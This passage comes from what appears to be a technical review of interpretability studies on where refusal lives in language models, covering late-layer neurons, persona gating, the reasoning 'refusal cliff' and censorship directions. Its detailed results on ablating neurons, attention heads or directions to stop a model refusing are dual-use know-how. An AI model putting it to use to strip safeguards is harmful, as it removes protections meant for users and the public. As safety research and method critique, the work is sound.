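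Three in 520 is only a rough estimate of harmful help, however. Some of the unclear replies began to do what the user asked, including one that started an article denying climate change. And the example of harmful compliance that Liu and colleagues print calls the requested software illegal and unethical. Most replies clearly still withheld help, but about a fifth were neither refusals nor warnings, and it's impossible to know what those contained without reading them in full.

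### Three layers of safety behaviour

Liu and colleagues describe safety in Qwen3-4B as three layers of behaviour, which they exposed by removing more and more neurons.

| Neurons removed | Typical reply to a harmful request |
|---|---|
| 0–50 | A stock refusal |
| 50–200 | A warning that the act is illegal or dangerous |
| More than 200 | A factual argument against the premise of the request |

They argue that post-training added the stock refusal as a thin layer over knowledge of harm from pretraining. They report that the warnings remained after they removed 500 neurons and that nothing they tried eliminated the factual arguments. When they removed 1,000 neurons, all 14 prompts in the small test were scored as answered instead of refused, but that test probably doesn't distinguish warnings from answers.

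The order in which the behaviours disappear was observed, but their origin in pretraining is an interpretation. Checking whether the base model gives the same warnings could support it. The result shows that the warnings don't depend on these neurons, but they may not be robust in general, since they could still depend on attention heads or earlier layers.

Gemma-2-9B's wording changes in a similar way. When *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* removed features linked to harmful content at layer 31, replies like "I cannot provide instructions" became statements like "This is a dangerous request". But the evaluation used only 10–20 prompts per category.

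A signal in the middle layers can also affect how a model words a refusal without changing whether it refuses. Gemma already refuses prompts that ask about its own instructions. When the same study added a direction for harmful requests at layer 20 on these prompts, Gemma still refused, but phrases about danger and harm rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. With random directions of the same size, the rate was at most 2.2.

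Removing late neurons had much weaker effects, or none, in some Llama and Gemma models. Liu and colleagues propose using the FFN/Skip ratio to predict where it will work.

### A gate on a refusal that already exists

Late gating is a stronger claim than late writing because it requires that the model has already computed a refusal and that a later stage can stop it from reaching the output. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, argue that the model's persona acts as such a gate in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

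They computed a "compliant persona" direction by averaging activations under instructions to answer fully and subtracting the average under instructions to withhold information. Adding this direction at layer 20 reduced refusals sharply. They then tried to restore refusal, either by adding a refusal direction or by removing the persona direction. The table gives the share of 313 harmful requests that each model refused.

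| Condition | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 97% | 69% |
| Persona direction added at layer 20 | 2% | 32% |
| Same, with refusal direction added at layer 14 | 3% | 23% |
| Same, with refusal direction added at layer 22 | 43% | 70% |
| Same, with refusal direction added at layers 22 and 24 | 66% | 70% |
| Persona direction added, then removed at layer 20 | 97% | 67% |
| Persona direction added, then removed at layer 22 | 86% | 76% |
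| Persona direction added, then removed at layer 24 | 50% | 38% |
| Persona direction added, random direction removed at layer 22 | 2% | 32% |

A refusal signal restored refusal after layer 20 but not before it, so Zhong and Li conclude that the persona blocks the expression of refusal rather than its computation. Removing the persona direction at layer 18 also failed, which they take as more evidence for a narrow late window.

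However, the position of this window largely follows from the experiment's design. Zhong and Li always inserted the persona direction at layer 20, so there was nothing to remove at layer 18. Removing the direction at layer 20, immediately after adding it, nearly undoes the intervention and would restore refusal under almost any theory. To locate a gate, they would need to insert the persona direction at several depths, or induce the persona with an ordinary instruction, and see where its effect arises.

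The removals at layers 22 and 24 are more informative. In Llama, the removal at layer 22 restored most of the refusal, but the one at layer 24 restored only about half, so the model had already turned part of the persona signal into something else by layer 24.

The failure of the early refusal signal is also hard to interpret. In Llama, removing the persona direction at layer 22 restored refusal to 86%, but only to 32% if the researchers had also added the refusal direction at layer 14. In combination with the persona, the early addition therefore made refusal less likely. One safety classifier rated 98% of the replies with persona and early refusal signal as unsafe, but another judge found almost no harmful information in them, so the replies may have been broken. Zhong and Li acknowledge that early addition may cause a separate failure, and they base their main claim on removing the persona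 direction.

The experiment had no control that added a random direction of the same size at layer 20, so general disruption could explain some of the initial fall in refusals. Replies to 50 harmless questions stayed coherent, though, which is some evidence against this. The persona direction also partly captures refusal, because several of the withholding instructions told the model to refuse or deflect. But its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only −0.18 in Llama, so it wasn't just the refusal direction reversed.

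*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), which studies role-play requests, reports a very different cosine of +0.65 between its persona direction and refusal in the same Llama model. "Persona" evidently refers to more than one direction in these activations, and the gating result applies only to the one that Zhong and Li extracted.

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that, even without steering, Llama-3.1-8B tends to answer multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects when it must reply with a letter, although it refuses most of them when they are asked as open questions. Removing ten attention heads that promote the answer letter, all from roughly the last eight layers, lowered the probability of the right letter from 0.77 to about 0.65 and raised the probability of a refusal from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Removing random heads from the same layers changed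 little.

Removing the heads raised the probability of refusal more than sixfold. Some increase was inevitable because the right letter became less likely, but the total probability of everything except the right letter rose by only about half. The heads therefore seem to suppress refusal specifically. However, refusal remained unlikely after their removal, and the effect was weaker in Qwen3-8B.

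### Refusal lost at the end of the reasoning

A reasoning model ends its written chain of thought with a fixed series of tokens before it answers. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe to predict refusal from the last layer's activations and applied it at each token of the chain of thought, including these closing tokens.

In poorly aligned models, such as small ones distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the predicted probability of refusal rose during the reasoning and levelled off about as high as in well-aligned models. It then dropped sharply at the closing tokens, and the model went on to help. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. The cliff was largest in the deeper layers and small or absent in Phi-4-reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking. Cutting the reasoning short made the cliff smaller and refusals more common.

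They interpret the high plateau as an intention to refuse that the model later suppresses. But they trained the probe on harmful prompts that were refused and harmless ones that were answered, so, like a difference of means, it may be detecting harm. The plateau would then be a sign that the model recognizes harm. They also trained the probe only at the final token, so its readings in the middle of a chain of thought are less trustworthy. The closing tokens alone probably don't cause the drop, because it doesn't occur on harmless prompts or in the well-aligned models.

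To find the cause, Yin and colleagues ran the probe separately on each attention head's output at the cliff. A few heads, mostly in deeper layers, lowered the refusal score, and they named these refusal suppression heads. Switching off the 3% of heads with the strongest effect reduced harmful replies to below 10%. Two of the unmodified models gave harmful replies to about a third of the requests in JailbreakBench, a standard test set.

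This is causal evidence that some heads promote harmful replies, so it is stronger than the probe's readings. But Yin and colleagues don't report removing the same number of random heads as a control, and they note that larger ablations can make the model's output collapse. It would therefore help to know how many replies became coherent refusals.

They also used the cliff to choose training data. Fine-tuning on the 700 examples with the largest drop cut harmful replies on JailbreakBench from about 32% to 3–5%, compared with 1–2.5% for the full set of 40,000 examples. This suggests that the models needed little new training to start refusing. The result isn't strong evidence for the cliff, because their main comparison doesn't include 700 randomly chosen examples.

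In reasoning models, late layers can also affect how the output begins. *First Token Matters* (2026) decoded the layers of one such model at its first generated token. The deep layers made "I" and "Sorry" less likely and "Okay" and "Alright" more likely, whether the model eventually refused the request or answered it. This suppression of refusing words is the opposite of late suppression as defined above, and its main effect is to start the reasoning. A refusal logit gap at this token would therefore be a poor predictor of whether the model will refuse.

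### A mediation study of the last layers

Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, locate harmful generation itself in the late layers. They studied six Qwen and Llama models, four of them base models, using pairs of prompts such as one request for a tutorial on making a bomb and another on making a book. They patched activations from the harmless run into the harmful one, and measured the indirect effect of each patched part $M$:

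$$\mathrm{IE}(M) = \lVert P_h - P_b\rVert - \lVert P_h^{*}(M) - P_b\rVert$$

$P_h$ and $P_b$ are the next-token probabilities after the harmful and the harmless prompt, and $P_h^{*}(M)$ are the probabilities after the swap. The bars mean the sum of the absolute differences over all tokens. A positive effect means the swap made the output closer to the harmless run's.

Effects were near zero in the middle of the network, positive in late layers and negative in the last layer. Feed-forward layers had larger effects than attention. Ganguli and Moraffah conclude that late feed-forward layers produce both the harmful content and a signal of its harmfulness, and that a few neurons in the last layer act on this signal as a gate.

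The measure doesn't support such a specific conclusion, because it doesn't distinguish refusal from compliance. Suppose a model refuses the harmful prompt with probability 0.9 and the harmless one with probability 0.1, and otherwise complies. The distance is 1.6. If a swap makes both outcomes equally likely on the harmful prompt, the distance falls to 0.8 and the effect is +0.8. By their reading, the component contributed to harmful behaviour, but here it was helping the model refuse. In a base model, the effect may reflect only the change of subject.

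The whole-layer results also don't fit the described method. Ganguli and Moraffah describe replacing every hidden state at a layer with its value from the harmless run. Later layers receive nothing else, so this should reproduce the harmless output exactly and give the largest possible effect at every layer. Effects near or below zero suggest that the swap was partial, or that the tokens of the two prompts didn't line up.

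In a closer look at one pair of prompts in Qwen2.5-7B, the swaps changed the top prediction from "calor" to tokens such as "shelter" and "shell". The study describes this as a bypass of the model's safeguards, but none of these words would normally open either a refusal or an answer. Steering the late layers with the largest effects improved the model's defence against harmful prompts by about 4%. The study therefore adds some evidence that late feed-forward layers carry differences between prompts into the output, but little evidence about how the model refuses.

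### Testing a model for late suppression

To confirm late suppression, a researcher would first have to track the scores of refusing and complying words separately through the late layers. Only differences between scores affect a model's output, so the researcher would need to compare each group's scores with the average over the whole vocabulary. If the late layers suppress compliance, the complying words' relative scores on harmful prompts should rise or hold steady through the middle of the network and then fall, while the refusing words gain little.

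The next step is to remove the late components that cause the fall in complying words, alongside the usual random controls. Those words should then recover on new harmful prompts. If the model also starts giving real answers, the components were suppressing compliance. If it gives warnings instead, as Qwen3-4B mostly did, the components control the form of the refusal and something else prevents the model from helping.

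Several results would count against late suppression. The complying words might not lead at any layer. The refusing words might overtake them while the complying words' scores stay the same, which would be late writing instead. The late layers might also push towards compliance, as they do at the first token of some reasoning models. For these models, the researcher should repeat the measurements at the start of the answer, after the reasoning ends.

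Other components may compensate when one is removed, so the researcher should also remove the components in groups before accepting a null result. Even that result would not rule out late gating. Testing for late gating requires a case in which the model complies even though its earlier layers carry the same refusal signal as when it refuses. The researcher would then need to show that changing only a late component restores the refusal.

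## A procedure for finding which mechanism a model uses

A researcher who tests a model for only one refusal mechanism may well find evidence for it, because many results fit more than one account. For instance, removing a direction can stop refusals even if a gate head wrote that direction and late neurons turned it into words. To tell the mechanisms apart, a researcher has to run several tests on the same model and compare the results with each account's predictions.

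### What each account predicts

The table includes a fourth possibility, in which refusal is spread over many components and none has a large effect alone. For the tests in the last two rows, the researcher starts with a harmful prompt that the model refuses but answers after a small change in wording. The researcher then copies activations from the refused version into the answered one, either in the early and middle layers or only near the output.

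| Test | Separable direction | Attention gate | Late-layer suppression | Spread over many components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one direction | Refusals stop | Refusals stop if the gate acts through that direction | Refusals stop if that direction drives the late neurons | Refusals become a little rarer, unless the components all write along it |
| Remove several directions | Little further change | Little further change once the gate's signal is gone | Little further change once the neurons' input is gone | Refusals fall further with each direction |
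| Swap one head between matched prompts | Small effect | Clear effect both ways, and later heads follow | Small effect | Small effects from many heads, larger ones from groups |
| Ablate late neurons | Refusals change their wording | Refusals change their wording, and the gate still works | Complying words recover and the model answers | Small effect |
| Restore the early signal | Refusal returns with the direction | Refusal returns with the gate's output | Refusal returns, but not if the late neurons stay off | Refusal partly returns |
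| Restore only the late signal | Little effect after the layers that read the direction | Refusal returns if the amplifiers' outputs do | Refusal returns | Refusal partly returns |

These predictions follow from the definitions, and real models will match them less neatly. The first row does little to distinguish the accounts. The best test for a gate is swapping heads, and the best test for late suppression is restoring the early signal while keeping the late neurons off.

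A model can fit both the first and last columns, because many components can each write a little along the same direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, Maskey and colleagues found no head with much influence on refusals of harmless requests, yet steering at layer 30 alone cut the rate of such refusals from 55% to about 18%.

Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues measured this spread directly in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026). They removed the refusal direction from the outputs of chosen attention and feed-forward layers instead of from the whole residual stream. In each of four models, removing it from 10–13 of these components produced 88–101% of the full effect. Those components made up 28–48% of the ones before the point where the direction was measured. A single direction can therefore control refusal even if about a dozen components produce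 it.

### Eight steps

1. Fix the behaviour and its measure, because the components that choose a refusal's opening words may not be the ones that withhold help.
2. Collect matched prompts, so that differences in the activations reflect harm and not length, subject or tone.
3. Locate the signal with methods that need few runs, since a causal test of every component would take too long.
4. Test necessity by removing each candidate or swapping it out. This shows whether refusal depends on it.
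5. Test sufficiency by copying the candidate's activation into a run without a refusal, because a component can support a refusal without being able to start one.
6. Run controls, since almost any large edit can change the replies and a faulty one can hide a real effect.
7. Repeat the tests on held-out prompts, because a search over thousands of components will find some that fit the first prompts by chance.
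8. Check for redundancy by removing candidates together, because a backup can hide the effect of removing one.

This sequence combines published tests. Researchers have validated some of its parts, but none of the studies described here runs all eight steps or compares all four accounts on one model.

### Preparing the measurement

A measure that covers only the first word of the reply can miss the mechanism. Liu and colleagues selected a separate group of neurons for each of the first four tokens of a refusal such as "I can't provide". In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the group for "I" produced no compliant replies on 16 prompts, while removing the group for "'t" produced 14. Removing all four groups produced only one, a result they don't explain. For models that write out their reasoning, *Beyond Shallow Alignment* deletes the reasoning before classifying the reply.

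It also helps to put the effects of different swaps on one scale. If $F$ is the refusal logit gap, the effect of copying an activation from a harmless run into a harmful one is

$$E = \frac{F_{\text{patched}} - F_{\text{harmful}}}{F_{\text{harmless}} - F_{\text{harmful}}}$$

If the gaps are 5 and −3 for the two prompts and 1 after the swap, $E$ is 0.5, so the swap closed half the difference. If the original gaps were 5 and 4, a change of one unit would count as a complete effect. The prompts in each pair should therefore be worded similarly, but the model should treat them clearly differently.

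The number of prompts matters most for the methods used to locate the signal. Frank resampled his 24 pairs for Qwen3-8B and measured the overlap between the resulting top-ten lists of heads, which is the number of heads two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. The overlap was 0.66 for direct logit attribution, 0.92 for ablation and 1.0 for interchange. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search (2026)* finds neurons with 8 harmful and 8 harmless prompts for some tasks but uses 100 of each for its benchmark evaluation. It also excludes neurons that are among the most active on at least 80% of varied prompts, since these are unlikely to be specific to refusal.

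A researcher should search with more than one method. For Llama-3.3-70B, Frank's first screen selected a head in layer 77, but a second method found one in layer 26 with higher necessity. A signal may also be easiest to read far from where it has its effect. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate (2026)*, a study of how small changes to a prompt make models fail, finds that patching works best in early layers, although the sign of failure appears in late ones.

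### Testing the candidates

A causal test should measure something other than the quantity used to choose the candidates. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals (2026)* selects attention heads whose outputs align with a shared refusal direction. Ablating the top five reduces activation along that direction more than ablating random heads does, which is almost inevitable given how the study selected them. The paper cautions that this doesn't establish a complete causal circuit. A change in the model's replies would be better evidence.

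Liu and colleagues tested the same 50 late neurons in Qwen3-4B for necessity, sufficiency and restoration. The ablation described earlier was the necessity test. To test sufficiency, they copied the neurons' activations from harmful prompts into harmless ones, which accounted for 89.5% of the difference in the refusal logit gap. To test restoration, they restored the neurons' original activations after a small change to the prompt had weakened refusal, which recovered 107.7% of the lost gap.

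*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers (2026)*, which studies factual questions, treats any recovery above 100% as a sign of an invalid patch. This seems too strict, because if some components support refusal and others oppose it, restoring only the supporting ones can push recovery above 100%. The paper has better grounds for excluding one model, StableLM-2, in which patches at every layer recovered the whole effect or more. Such a uniform result can't show which layers matter, and it may mean that the patch replaced the model's entire state.

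Researchers can catch faulty patches simply by trying one whose result they know in advance. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* requires at least 80% success on such an identity check before it relies on a model's patching results. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, both common in refusal research, reached only 60% and 67%, so the study treats its results for them as exploratory.

A positive control can also show that a test cannot detect what it is meant to detect. Reblitz-Richardson wanted to measure how far the refusal direction in OLMo-3 overlaps with moral content at the token just before the reply. At that token, even directions known to carry moral content overlapped by only 0.40–0.47, below the 0.56 that random directions can reach. A low overlap for the refusal direction there would therefore not have been evidence that it lacks moral content.

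Chu and colleagues averaged their random control over ten selections, which is more than most studies do, but they drew the components from the whole network rather than from the same depth as the candidates. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* adds a different control by looking for the same structure in base models.

### New prompts and missing backups

Siu and colleagues provide the best published example of the last two steps. They computed the direction on 256 prompts, chose the components on another 463 and reported results on 512 more. However, they also used those last 512 prompts to choose the layer that supplied the direction, so the full effect is probably somewhat inflated. The share of the effect that each group of components accounts for should be less affected.

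To check for redundancy, they also removed the direction from all the components they had left out. This produced about 2% of the full effect in Gemma-2-2B and 3% in Phi-4-mini, but 18% in Mistral-Small-3.2 and 35% in Qwen3-4B. They conclude that the last two models encode refusal more redundantly.

If a model has a backup, refusal should survive the loss of either group and stop only when both are gone. In Qwen3-4B, removing the direction from the chosen components gave 91% of the effect, and removing it from the rest gave 35%. These add up to more than 100%, so on some prompts either removal alone was probably enough to end refusal, meaning the model needed both groups to refuse. This is better evidence that refusal is spread out than that it has a backup.

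Testing components in groups can also show how much a leading candidate contributes. In Phi-4-mini, Frank swapped ten heads from five layers together and found that the group's necessity was 3.3 times that of the gate alone. The gate is important, but it accounts for less than a third of the group's necessity.

### Results that leave the diagnosis open

Joshi and colleagues use the term equivalence class for a set of hypotheses that the available tests can't distinguish. The procedure will often yield such a set rather than a single mechanism.

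| Result | Explanations still open | What could separate them |
|---|---|---|
| No single component or direction matters | Refusal is spread out, or the search missed its location | Patching several consecutive layers and removing groups |
| The tests for all three mechanisms succeed | They are stages of one path, or separate routes that each matter | Blocking one and checking whether the others still respond |
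| Removing a candidate stops refusal, but inserting it doesn't start one | It supports a refusal begun elsewhere, or the edit disrupted the model | Replacing it with its normal activation from a harmless prompt |
| Inserting a candidate starts a refusal, but removing it changes nothing | The model has a backup, or it responds to a signal that it doesn't normally use | Removing the candidate together with possible backups |
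| Refusals stop, but the new replies are warnings or nonsense | The candidate controls wording, or the edit damaged the model | Reading complete replies, including those to harmless prompts |

A small sample can't rule out that an intervention works in other cases. If an intervention reverses none of 10 refusals, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). If it reverses none of 100, the limit is 3%. A result can also depend on how the researcher processes the data. Reblitz-Richardson found that the separation between refusal and moral judgment in Qwen2.5-7B was small and changed when he standardised the activations, so he treats this result as weaker evidence than those for OLMo-3 and Llama.

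No study has measured how often the table of predictions leads to the right diagnosis. Measuring this would require models whose refusal mechanism researchers already know. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models (2026)* may offer a way to make such a model. Its training method finds a refusal direction, removes it and retrains the model to refuse without it, then repeats the process. If the training works, the model should still refuse when researchers remove one direction, but not when they remove all of them. Researchers could then use the model to test whether the procedure detects redundant refusal directions.

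### A shortcut from the last layer

Liu and colleagues propose replacing much of this work with one number, the FFN/Skip ratio. Let $f$ be the output of the last feed-forward layer, $x$ the residual stream entering the last layer, and $u$ the direction from complying to refusing words. Then

$$\text{FFN/Skip} = \frac{|u\cdot f|}{|u\cdot x|}$$

If the stream carries a refusal logit gap of 10 into the last layer and the feed-forward layer adds 4, the ratio is 0.4. Liu and colleagues take a ratio above 0.3 to mean that feed-forward neurons control the behaviour, and one below 0.2 to mean that it depends on distributed attention. They acknowledge that they chose these thresholds after seeing the data. A ratio between 0.2 and 0.3 gives no clear diagnosis.

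Computing the ratio takes only one run per prompt and no training. Testing the neurons directly doesn't take much compute either. Liu and colleagues estimate about 150 extra runs for validation, and their whole pipeline takes under ten minutes for a model with 4 billion parameters on a single data-centre GPU. Using the ratio instead would save much more compute on large models.

The formula can mislead in three ways. It ignores the sign of the contribution, so a last layer that weakens refusal by 4 gets the same ratio as one that strengthens it by 4. It also counts only the last layer, but the 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B span at least seven layers. The earlier neurons' contributions are part of $x$, so the neurons the ratio is meant to detect can make it smaller. And if $u\cdot x$ is close to zero, the ratio can be very large for a layer that adds little.

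Liu and colleagues report that, across 13 models, the ratio accounts for 81% of the variation in how much the refusal gap falls when they ablate the neurons they identified ($R^2 = 0.81$). For a version that counts only the feed-forward layer, they report an $R^2$ of 0.52. But their formula for the ratio also counts only the feed-forward layer, while their discussion describes the ratio as the total contribution of the last layer, including attention. The 0.81 may therefore be for a different quantity from the one their formula defines.

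They also list the ratio and the effect of removing 50 neurons for six models in a comparison with other methods.

| Model | FFN/Skip | Fall in refusal logit gap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.23 | 58% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.34 | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | 30% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.57 | 61% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.62 | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.06 | 57% |

For these six, $R^2$ is only 0.11, and the model with the lowest ratio has the second-largest effect. The six don't include models such as Gemma-2-9B, where ablation had no effect. A few such models could account for much of the better fit across the full set. To test the ratio, researchers would need to fix the thresholds first and then try them on new models.

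Liu and colleagues give inconsistent advice on direction injection, which adds $u$ to the residual stream. They recommend it for behaviours with a ratio below 0.2, but also state that it works only between 0.3 and 1.1. They tested it by trying to make 19 models answer English prompts in Chinese, not by trying to change refusal. It worked in three models, with ratios of 0.49, 0.57 and 1.03, and failed in every model below 0.2. It also failed in Qwen3.5-2B, which has a ratio of 0.43 and the bilingual training that they consider necessary.

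The two ranges might refer to different ratios, because $u$ depends on which words the researcher compares. In Qwen3-4B, the ratio is 0.57 for refusal and 0.20 for the choice of language. But Liu and colleagues don't draw this distinction, and it wouldn't resolve the other discrepancies. They list Qwen2.5-7B at both 1.06 and 6.10, and Qwen3.5-4B at both 0.32 and 0.14. The first value in each pair puts the model in the range where injection should work, but injection failed in both models. They also list Llama-3.1-8B at both 0.36 and 0.22, which are on opposite sides of the 0.3 threshold.

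The ratio is therefore at most a hint about whether late feed-forward neurons matter. It contains no information about individual heads, so a low value isn't evidence for a gate. Even when the value is high, a single direction in earlier layers could be driving the late neurons.

### Late Decision and Early Divergence

*The Geometry of Refusal* (Ratnakar and Vats, 2026) proposes a second shortcut, which classifies models by the depth at which harmful and safe runs diverge. It measures this with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. In Llama-3.1, the KL divergence stays near zero through 95% of the network, a pattern the paper calls Late Decision. In Qwen-2.5, it rises at about 40% of the depth, which the paper calls Early Divergence. The paper shows these curves for only these two models.

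The main supporting evidence comes from changing the models' output scores. On one set of harmful requests, a strong change made Qwen2.5-7B give harmful answers in only 68.5% of cases, but the Llama models did so in over 96%. On another set, with a weaker change, the rates were much closer, at 90% for Qwen2.5-7B and 95% for Llama-3.1-8B. In any case, every refusal mechanism acts through the output scores, so changing them can override a refusal no matter which layer produced it.

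Ratnakar and Vats also point out that their method produced harmful answers to 73% of requests in Llama 2, compared with 22.6% when Arditi and colleagues removed a direction from the activations. They take this as evidence that refusal in Llama 2 is concentrated at the output. But the lower figure comes from Llama 2 with its default system prompt, which makes removing the direction much less effective. Ratnakar and Vats used their own system prompts, which probably explain the difference better than where refusal happens.

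Their conclusion that Llama-3.1 processes harmful and safe requests identically until the last layers is also hard to reconcile with other experiments. Zhong and Li sharply reduced refusals in Llama-3.1-8B by adding a direction at layer 20 of 32, and the informal comparison of seven small models found the most effective refusal directions for that model in roughly the first third of its layers. Since KL divergence compares probabilities, not activations, the curve may show only when a difference appears in the word scores.

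The taxonomy can't identify the component responsible either. A late rise could come from late writing, late suppression or a late gate, while an early rise may mean only that the model has detected harm. Ratnakar and Vats also acknowledge that they can't tell whether the difference between the two models comes from the network's design or from training.

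## How the mechanism differs between model families, and why

The most useful evidence on how model families differ comes from studies that ran one test on several models. When two families are tested differently, a difference in the results may come from the tests rather than the models. Models in the same family may also refuse in different ways, so a claim such as "Llama decides late" may not be true of every Llama model.

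### The same ablation in four models

Liu and colleagues repeated their Qwen3-4B experiment on other models. In each one, they chose 50 feed-forward neurons by the same method, removed them and measured how much the refusal logit gap fell.

| Model | Fall in refusal logit gap | FFN/Skip ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39% | 0.62 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 39% | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | – |

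They conclude that Qwen concentrates refusal in a few feed-forward neurons, Llama distributes it, and Gemma shields it behind an extra normalisation step.

Llama-3.2-3B doesn't fit this description well. The researchers take a high FFN/Skip ratio to mean that feed-forward neurons control the behaviour, and they call this model's ratio the highest they measured for refusal, although they also list 1.06 for Qwen2.5-7B. The gap fell by the same amount in Gemma-3-4B, whose ratio is only a third of Llama's.

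The difference between Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B is also less certain than the table suggests. The paper reports falls of 34%, 39% and 47% in different experiments that removed 50 neurons from Llama-3.2-3B. The experiment with the 47% fall used the same protocol on both models, and the fall in Qwen3-4B was 49%.

The two models' replies in that experiment differed much more. Qwen3-4B stopped refusing 12 of the 14 prompts it had refused, while Llama-3.2-3B stopped refusing only 5 of 12. Removing 1,000 neurons ended all 12 of Llama's refusals but degraded about half of its replies. So the two models respond differently to the ablation, but the refusal logit gap doesn't reliably show the difference.

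### Same topic, different replies

In his study of political censorship, Frank compared nine open-weight models from five developers: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu, OpenBMB and Microsoft. Probes could detect politically sensitive questions in all nine, but the models handled those questions very differently. The table shows how people classified four models' replies to 16 questions in Chinese. Each model answered every question twice, once unedited and once after Frank removed an unrelated direction as a control, giving 32 replies per model. Removing that direction did not change the amount of propaganda. A reply can count in more than one column.

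| Model | Accurate | Propaganda | Evasive | Refused | Factual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% | 34% |
| GLM-4-9B | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% | 19% |

Two people classified the replies independently. They agreed perfectly on refusals, well on propaganda, moderately on factual errors, and least on evasion. GLM-4-9B's refusals contradict Frank's later statement that this model never refuses political questions.

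Frank then edited the activations of four models. He computed a political direction from the difference between sensitive and control questions, and subtracted a multiple of each activation's component along it. He reports that GLM-4-9B, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Phi-4-mini then answered accurately, while Qwen3-8B made up facts. For example, it described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen Square. Frank concludes that Qwen3-8B stores its censorship policy together with its knowledge of the subject, while the other three store them separately.

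There is little evidence for the first part of this result. The results for the other models, converted from percentages to counts, are as follows.

| Edit | Accurate | Partly factual | Evasive | Made up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 32 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Political direction | 17 of 32 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Safety direction | 14 of 32 | 11 | 5 | 2 |

The experiment doesn't show that removing the political direction restores factual answers. Most replies were already at least partly factual before any edit. Editing the political direction raised the number of accurate or partly factual replies from 20 to 24, but editing the direction for ordinary safety refusals raised it to 25. There were also few refusals to remove. On a set of 48 questions, the unedited GLM-4-9B refused five times, Phi-4-mini three times and DeepSeek-R1-7B twice.

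The result for Qwen3-8B is much clearer. Of 96 replies after the edit, 39% described the wrong event, 20% gave the wrong date, 14% lost the topic, 19% were garbled and only 1% were accurate. Frank's headline figure of 72% for made-up content seems to include the replies that lost the topic.

It is harder to say whether the cause is the way this model stores its knowledge. Frank subtracted between 2 and 20 times the component. Like his edits to attention heads, this reverses the component instead of removing it, and it may push activations far outside the model's normal range. His main control, an edit along the safety direction, produced no wrong events in Qwen3-8B. But the size of the edit is proportional to the component it reverses, and political questions probably have a smaller component along the safety direction, so the control edit may have been much weaker.

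The direction may represent the question's subject as well as the policy. It comes from comparing questions about subjects like Tiananmen with questions about others, so reversing it could make the model lose track of what the question was about. This could happen in any model. The replies from Qwen3-8B also came from a different experiment than those from the other three models.

Frank also compared each model's political direction with its safety direction. They were nearly perpendicular in Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-R1-7B, Phi-4-mini and Yi-1.5-9B, but in an early layer of GLM-4-9B their cosine was 0.93. When Frank recomputed the political direction from a broader set of questions, the cosine for GLM-4-9B fell to 0.16, with a confidence interval that included zero, so the comparison no longer suggested a difference between developers.

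Finally, he used the political direction from Qwen3-8B to edit GLM-4-9B. That direction had a cosine similarity of 0.004 with GLM-4-9B's own, and the edit didn't noticeably change the number of refusals. Two models trained separately can represent the same thing along entirely different directions, so this result isn't evidence that their mechanisms differ.

### Network design: Gemma's extra normalisation

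Liu and colleagues attribute the 0% result for Gemma-2-9B to network design. As mentioned earlier, Gemma models rescale a feed-forward layer's output $o$ before adding it to the residual stream $x$:

$$x' = x + \gamma \odot \frac{o}{\mathrm{rms}(o)}$$

Here $\mathrm{rms}(o)$ is the typical size of the numbers in $o$, and $\gamma$ is a list of learned weights, one for each number in $o$. If removing some neurons makes $o$ smaller, the rescaling enlarges what is left.

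Rescaling a layer's output can hide the effect of an ablation. Suppose the output has only two numbers, the first of which pushes towards refusal, and the model rescales the output to length 1. An output of (8, 0.5) then pushes towards refusal with a strength of 0.998. If an ablation halves the first number, the output becomes (4, 0.5) before rescaling, and the strength is still 0.992.

However, the effect depends on what else the layer writes. If the output starts as (6, 8), halving the first number reduces the strength after rescaling from 0.6 to 0.35. Rescaling restores the output's length but not its direction, so it could completely hide an ablation only if nearly everything the layer writes pushes towards refusal. That is unlikely in a layer that also does other work.

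Other results from Liu and colleagues also count against this explanation. The ablation worked in Gemma-3-4B but failed again in a Gemma-4 model. The researchers say that Gemma 3 has a different architecture, but elsewhere they describe Gemma models in general as having the extra normalisation. Removing neurons in Gemma-2-9B also affected sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false claims, which would not have happened if normalisation hid the effect of every ablation.

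Another possible cause is an interaction between components. Feed-forward neurons in earlier layers of Gemma-2-9B seem to carry a refusal signal that attention cancels before the output. This explanation doesn't require normalisation.

A third possibility is that the method chose the wrong neurons. It ranks them by how strongly their output vectors favour refusing words, and the extra normalisation makes this calculation wrong. Liu and colleagues corrected for this by slightly raising and lowering each neuron's activation $a_n$ and measuring the change in the refusal logit gap:

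$$\frac{F(a_n+\epsilon)-F(a_n-\epsilon)}{2\epsilon}$$

The correction removed false positives in the early layers. If the 0% result used the uncorrected ranking, it may be due more to errors in the ranking than to how Gemma works.

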